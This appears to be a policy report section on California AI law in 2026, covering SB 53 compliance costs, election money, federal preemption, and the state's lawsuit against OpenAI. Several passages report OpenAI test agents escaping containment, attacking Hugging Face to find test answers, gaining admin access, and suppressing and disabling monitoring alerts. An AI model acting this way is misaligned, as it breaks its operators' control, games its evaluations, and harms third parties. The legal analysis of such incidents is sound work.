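The large developers' conduct is fairly good evidence that they can afford to comply with SB 53. None of the five had to write a safety policy from scratch. Compliance would take more work for a company that had made few earlier safety commitments, or for one that grew quickly past $500 million in revenue without a safety team.

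Compliance may also have cost little partly because companies have done the minimum. If California insisted on detailed training data summaries, or on frameworks with firm limits, companies would spend more to comply and the laws would be more useful. The low cost so far is therefore a weak argument for stricter versions.

There is much less evidence about small firms. In the Chamber's survey, 65% of small businesses were worried about litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. A third said they would use AI less if they had to comply with rules like Colorado's and California's. These answers reflect what owners expect, and many of those owners may never have to comply with such a law.

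The App Association (2025), which represents app developers, cites an EU-funded study in which compliance made up about 17% of the cost of building a regulated AI system. The study was about European regulation, and no California law in force is closely comparable. If a California law did lead to the same share, a startup that spent $1 million on a product would spend about $170,000 of it on compliance.

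Rinehart also estimated the cost of AB 1018, the 2025 California bill on automated decisions. *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* (2025) puts it at $2 million to $6 million per company over ten years. The figures came from four AI models, and the bill had not passed. Still, even the low estimate, $200,000 a year, would be a serious expense for a startup with revenue of $2 million, so laws of this kind raise more concern for small firms than SB 53 does.

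None of these estimates covers AB 2013, SB 942 or SB 243, which do apply to small companies. They also leave out Adam's Law, whose age checks and audits will probably cost chatbot companies more than SB 243 does. Most of the duties in Adam's Law start in July 2027, and a survey of what small chatbot companies spend after that would be more useful than another projection.

### Money in the 2026 elections

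Companies and investors also tried to influence who would write the next laws. Leading the Future, a political group backed by a16z and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It opposes what it considers excessive state regulation. By November it was targeting Bores, who was running for Congress from New York. Bores used the attention to raise money and told CNBC that if his opponents were scared of regulators who understood their business, "they are telling on themselves," according to Newsio's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act* (2025).

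Tech Brew (2025) reported that venture capital firms and industry groups were lobbying against the RAISE Act while it awaited Hochul's signature. The version that became law was much weaker. For example, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. The effect of the lobbying is hard to separate from that of Hochul's own wish to bring the act closer to SB 53.

Anthropic took the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safety rules and backed Scott Wiener's successful run for the House. His win is weak evidence that the money worked, because he was already a well-known state senator from San Francisco.

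In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, so the donations by its president, Brockman, don't fully reflect the company's position. He gave as an individual, and he and the company may want different things.

The sums are far larger than the likely cost of complying with SB 53. At $1.1 million a year, $100 million would pay for one company's compliance for about 90 years. Leading the Future's donors are probably more worried about laws states haven't passed yet, such as limits on how companies build models or broader liability for the harm models cause.

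## How California's officials responded

Federal pressure does not seem to have changed much in California. In the year after the December 2025 order, Newsom signed stricter laws on chatbots and AI-generated content, and Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. He sued under general laws that are much older than SB 53 and might survive a federal statute that displaces only state AI laws.

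### First reactions to the order

Newsom attacked the order on the day Trump signed it. "They're running a con," he said of Trump and Sacks in a statement from the California Governor's Office, *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025). The statement lists the state laws he thought were at risk, including those on frontier models, child safety, sexually explicit deepfakes and performers' digital likenesses. It does not announce a lawsuit or any change to those laws.

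Newsom also argued that California had regulated AI without driving companies away. His office said the state was home to 33 of the top 50 privately held AI companies, and that Bay Area startups attracted 51% of American AI startup funding in the year to mid-2025. The funding figures predate SB 53, so although they suggest that investors tolerated the state's earlier AI laws, they are not evidence about the newer ones.

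Bonta was more cautious. His office had already sued the Trump administration 49 times in 2025, but the day after the signing he said it was too early to decide whether to sue over the order. "We don't sue until there's action that we can take," he said, according to KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates*. Waiting was sensible because the order changed no California law by itself. A better time to sue would have come if the Commerce Department had listed a California law as onerous or withheld broadband money, but the department missed its deadline for the list.

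Legislators were angrier. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who has written several AI bills, called the order "a dangerous attack on states' constitutional authority." State Senator Josh Becker promised not to let "corporate interests and Washington bureaucrats" take over the field (Office of State Senator Josh Becker, *California State Senator Becker 'Slams' President Trump's Executive Order*, 2025). Becker told KQED he did not know whether the order affected SB 243, because part of that law protects children and part covers everyone. His uncertainty was reasonable, but he did not suggest delaying enforcement until the question was settled.

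Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta's office also planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the new laws. The state needed them because lawyers alone would struggle to judge whether a company had tested a model properly.

### What California enacted in 2026

Newsom had vetoed strict AI bills before the federal order. He rejected SB 1047 in 2024 and AB 1064, a bill on children's chatbots, in October 2025, the latter because he thought it might in effect ban minors from using them. A veto after the order is therefore weak evidence that he was giving in to federal pressure.

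Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill on children's chatbots, two months before the executive order. Nine months after the order, he signed Adam's Law, which limits how long children can chat and requires operators to check ages. The order therefore did not stop him from signing a demanding law, but the comparison doesn't prove that it had no influence on him, because the two bills differ and OpenAI supported Adam's Law.

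SB 1000, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, is perhaps better evidence. It extended the state's rules on marking AI-generated content to small providers, and the burden on small firms is one of the main complaints of supporters of a national rule. The law also has little to do with child safety, so California could not count on the White House to spare it.

California's legislators may still have chosen some subjects with the federal government's position in mind. Adam's Law and AB 1709, the ban on addictive social media features for minors, both protect children, and the White House had said Congress should not override states' child safety laws. But such bills are popular for other reasons, and legislators were already working on them, including AB 1064, before the order.

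Newsom's clearest statement about deferring to federal law, in his signing message for SB 53, also came before the order. It applied only if national standards were at least as protective as California's, and the order set no such standards.

### What SB 53 has produced so far

The public has seen few results from SB 53 beyond the documents companies publish. Reports of critical safety incidents are confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to summarize them until 2027. The attorney general must also start publishing an annual summary of whistleblower reports that year. California does not appear to have announced any penalty under the act, including in response to the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex.

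This silence could mean companies are obeying the law, few incidents meet its definitions, or the state is not enforcing it strictly. The OpenAI case suggests the definitions are at least part of the reason. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 makes a loss of control reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, so most or all of those incidents may not have been reportable.

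In early October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If this met SB 53's conditions for deception by a model, OpenAI had to report it to the state even though nobody was hurt. These reports are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed one.

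### The investigation of OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days in July 2026. OpenAI had been testing experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. About 1,200 agents used a shared message board, and roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, taking about 17,600 actions, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). OpenAI later reported that the agents were looking for answers to their test questions.

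The state's case developed quickly:

- 9–13 July: Hugging Face's logs record the attack.
- 21 July: OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible.
- Early September: Bonta announces a formal investigation.
- 30 September: Bonta's office serves a subpoena on OpenAI.
- 16 November: Bonta sues in San Francisco Superior Court.

From the start, Bonta monitored AI companies' compliance with more than the AI laws. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) cites a Politico report that he was watching whether they complied with state law on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. His office's announcement of the subpoena, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), also refers to monitoring the industry's compliance with "California laws" in general.

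Bonta already had some influence over OpenAI. In 2025 he was one of the officials who cleared the company's restructuring, and in return OpenAI signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. The agreement gives California a way to make demands of OpenAI that no AI statute provides, but the state got it only because OpenAI needed its consent to restructure.

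The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of answering the state's investigative subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts," and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bonta also alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) describes this as an accusation that OpenAI obstructed the investigation.

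### What the state alleges

Bonta mainly alleges that the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases, but Bonta says it deliberately omitted or removed them while training and experimenting with new models. He says it then tested models in an environment they could escape from, knowing the models were dangerous. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped.

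Some of those signs came from other websites. The state alleges that in May and June, OpenAI's agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a site where programmers share code, and made about 17,000 edits to a site called DseWiki. RubyGems suspended new registrations for several days in May, and its administrators removed more than 500 packages. Bonta also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI itself.

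The other half of the case concerns OpenAI's assurances to the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta calls those assurances misleading and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. OpenAI says it didn't learn that it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later, which is hard to reconcile with a promise of constant oversight.

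OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that since the attack, the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from instructions. He also promised to keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide safety standards.

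That reply does not dispute the main facts of the attack. Even if every lab has the same problem, that is a poor defense for a company whose agents broke into someone else's servers, though it is a good argument for rules that cover all labs. The safeguards OpenAI has added since July could help it more, because a judge may be less willing to order changes the company has already made. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

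### Which laws the suit uses

Bonta sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisances. He did not bring the suit under SB 53. The three laws work quite differently:

| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies only to AI | Yes | No | No |
| What the state must show | A breach of the act, such as a late incident report | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practice | An unreasonable interference that affects a community or many people |
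| Main remedies | Up to $1 million per violation | Court orders, repayment and up to $2,500 per violation | A court order to end the nuisance |
| Who else can sue | Nobody | Some local prosecutors, and people who lost money or property | Some local officials, and people with a special injury |

The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to end the alleged nuisance, give up profits from its risky practices and pay $2,500 for each proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* that the suit also seeks damages, which would compensate victims. But the complaint's title does not mention damages, and the Unfair Competition Law does not provide for them.

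The maximum penalty depends on how a court counts violations. If the court counted each of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, the maximum would be $44 million. If the court counted only 80 losses of control, the maximum would be $200,000, which is less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The court order therefore probably matters more than the penalty.

Bonta had sufficient reasons to use laws other than SB 53, whatever he thought about the risk of a federal override. SB 53 lets him seek penalties but has no provision for ordering a company to test its models more safely. It may not even have required OpenAI to report the attack.

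SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly. A business practice is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it violates another law, so the state could argue that a breach of SB 53 was also unfair competition. A federal override would threaten that argument more than the rest of the case, because the argument would fail if Congress had displaced the part of SB 53 it relied on.

The public nuisance claim is the more ambitious one. Typical nuisances include a polluted river or a blocked road, where the harm to the public is plain. Here the agents harmed a few websites, and the state has to argue that the danger extends to everyone who depends on internet-connected computers. California's courts have been fairly receptive to broad nuisance claims. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a state appeals court held paint companies responsible for a public nuisance for promoting lead paint for use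 in homes. Other states are stricter. Oklahoma's supreme court rejected a similar claim over opioid painkillers in 2021.

### Whether the suit would survive a federal override

Most of the federal proposals would displace state laws that single out AI and leave general laws in place. If Congress passed one of them while the suit was pending, these would be the likely effects:

| Federal proposal | Claim that OpenAI misled the public | Claim that its testing is a public nuisance |
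|---|---|---|
| House moratorium (2025) | Survives | Probably survives, because the nuisance law treats AI like other technology |
| White House recommendations | Survives | Doubtful, because states could not regulate how companies develop AI |
| June 2026 draft | Survives | Probably survives, because the draft preserved general laws |
| FRONTIER Act | Survives | Probably survives, but OpenAI could argue that it obstructs the federal scheme |
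| SAFE AI Act outline | Survives | Survives |

The claim about misleading statements is safer because it does not depend on how a model should be built. A court could order OpenAI to stop making promises about oversight that it does not keep, and the company could comply without changing any of its tests. Even the White House would let states keep their general laws on fraud and consumer protection.

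Congress can still override general state laws. In *Morales*, the airline case, it had displaced any state law "relating to" fares, and that included consumer protection laws. The June draft used the narrower phrase "specifically regulating." If a future bill displaced every state law relating to the development of AI, Bonta's whole suit could fail.

The FRONTIER Act might also block part of a remedy without blocking the claim itself. Suppose the Act passed, Bonta won, and the judge ordered OpenAI to tell California about every future loss of control. The Act would bar states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on AI developers, and OpenAI could argue that the order imposed one, even though the nuisance law does not mention AI. An order to keep test models off the internet would be less closely related to the Act's three subjects.

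A court order about future conduct generally has to follow the law in force when the judge issues it, so a federal override in 2027 could limit that order. Penalties for what OpenAI did in 2026 would be less vulnerable unless Congress expressly canceled them.

OpenAI has made a related argument in earlier cases. In August 2025, a woman suing the company in Hawaii over its safety practices argued that Congress had left AI to the states when it dropped the moratorium (Mealey's, *Woman Claiming OpenAI Abandoned Safety Efforts Says Congress Left AI To States*, 2025). According to MLex, OpenAI said an argument of this kind "lacks merit" and that courts may not decide "general policy grievances." It relied on the political question doctrine, which keeps federal courts out of matters that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the president.

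Neither argument is strong. The Senate's vote against the moratorium left existing law unchanged, so it gave states no new powers. The political question doctrine fits Bonta's case poorly because he sued in a state court under laws that such courts regularly apply. Courts have also let similar claims under general laws proceed against other AI companies. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss several claims against Character.AI over a boy's suicide, including claims of negligence and deceptive practices, according to National Law Review.

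### Regulating development through the courts

People who want a single national rule can object that suits like Bonta's would let states regulate AI development through the courts. The complaint lends some support to this objection. In it, Bonta calls for more "human oversight and control over AI model development," and an order to provide that oversight would dictate how OpenAI trains and tests its models. Such an order could also change common industry practice, since METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them.

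In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a private suit filed in November, four advocacy groups ask a San Francisco court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They argue that no reliable method exists for controlling frontier models and that the companies "must be stopped." If a judge agreed, an adequate order would probably have to halt much of the companies' work, going far beyond any California AI statute.

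The groups will have a harder time than Bonta because private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, must show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. But their suit uses one of the same laws as Bonta's, and that law has no limit comparable to the careful definitions in SB 53.

The companies would probably fail if they argued that SB 53 already sets California's rules for frontier safety and that judges should not add to them. The state supreme court held in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) that a business can escape the Unfair Competition Law if another statute permits what it did, but not merely because no statute prohibits it. SB 53 does not permit developers to test dangerous models in poorly contained environments.

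The objection also applies to almost any liability law, including the product liability that Sacks wants to keep for AI companies. He could answer that compensating an injured person is different from letting an attorney general redesign a company's testing. That distinction is fair, and it counts against the nuisance claim more than the claim about misleading statements.

*International Paper v. Ouellette* (1987) suggests a possible limit on such suits. Vermont landowners sued over waste from a paper mill across Lake Champlain in New York. The Supreme Court held that the federal Clean Water Act barred them from suing under Vermont's nuisance law, because the mill would then have to comply with the law of every state its waste reached, but that they could still sue under New York's. If courts treated AI the same way, California could bring nuisance claims against developers based there, while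 other states might have to rely on California's law.

This could matter because California is not alone. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm linked to ChatGPT. His ten claims include negligence, deceptive practices and public nuisance (ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*). By mid-November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over its chatbot, according to Boone. Uthmeier is a Republican, so a bill that blocked all such suits would upset officials in both parties.

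Replacing SB 53 with federal rules while still allowing these nuisance suits could make developers' legal position less predictable. SB 53 specifies what a company must publish and when. Under nuisance law, a company learns whether its safeguards were adequate only after something has gone wrong and a judge has heard the case, and judges in different states may disagree.

### The change of office in January 2027

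Newsom cannot serve a third term and leaves office on 4 January 2027, when the governor elected in November takes over. A new four-year term for the attorney general begins the same day. Bonta filed the suit against OpenAI on behalf of the people of California, so it does not depend on who holds either office. But an attorney general can settle a case, drop it or add claims, and is the only person who can seek penalties under SB 53.

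The new governor will have some influence over SB 53 even without new legislation. The Office of Emergency Services answers to the governor, so a governor who wanted to cooperate with the federal government could encourage the office to accept a federal incident-reporting standard that met the act's conditions.
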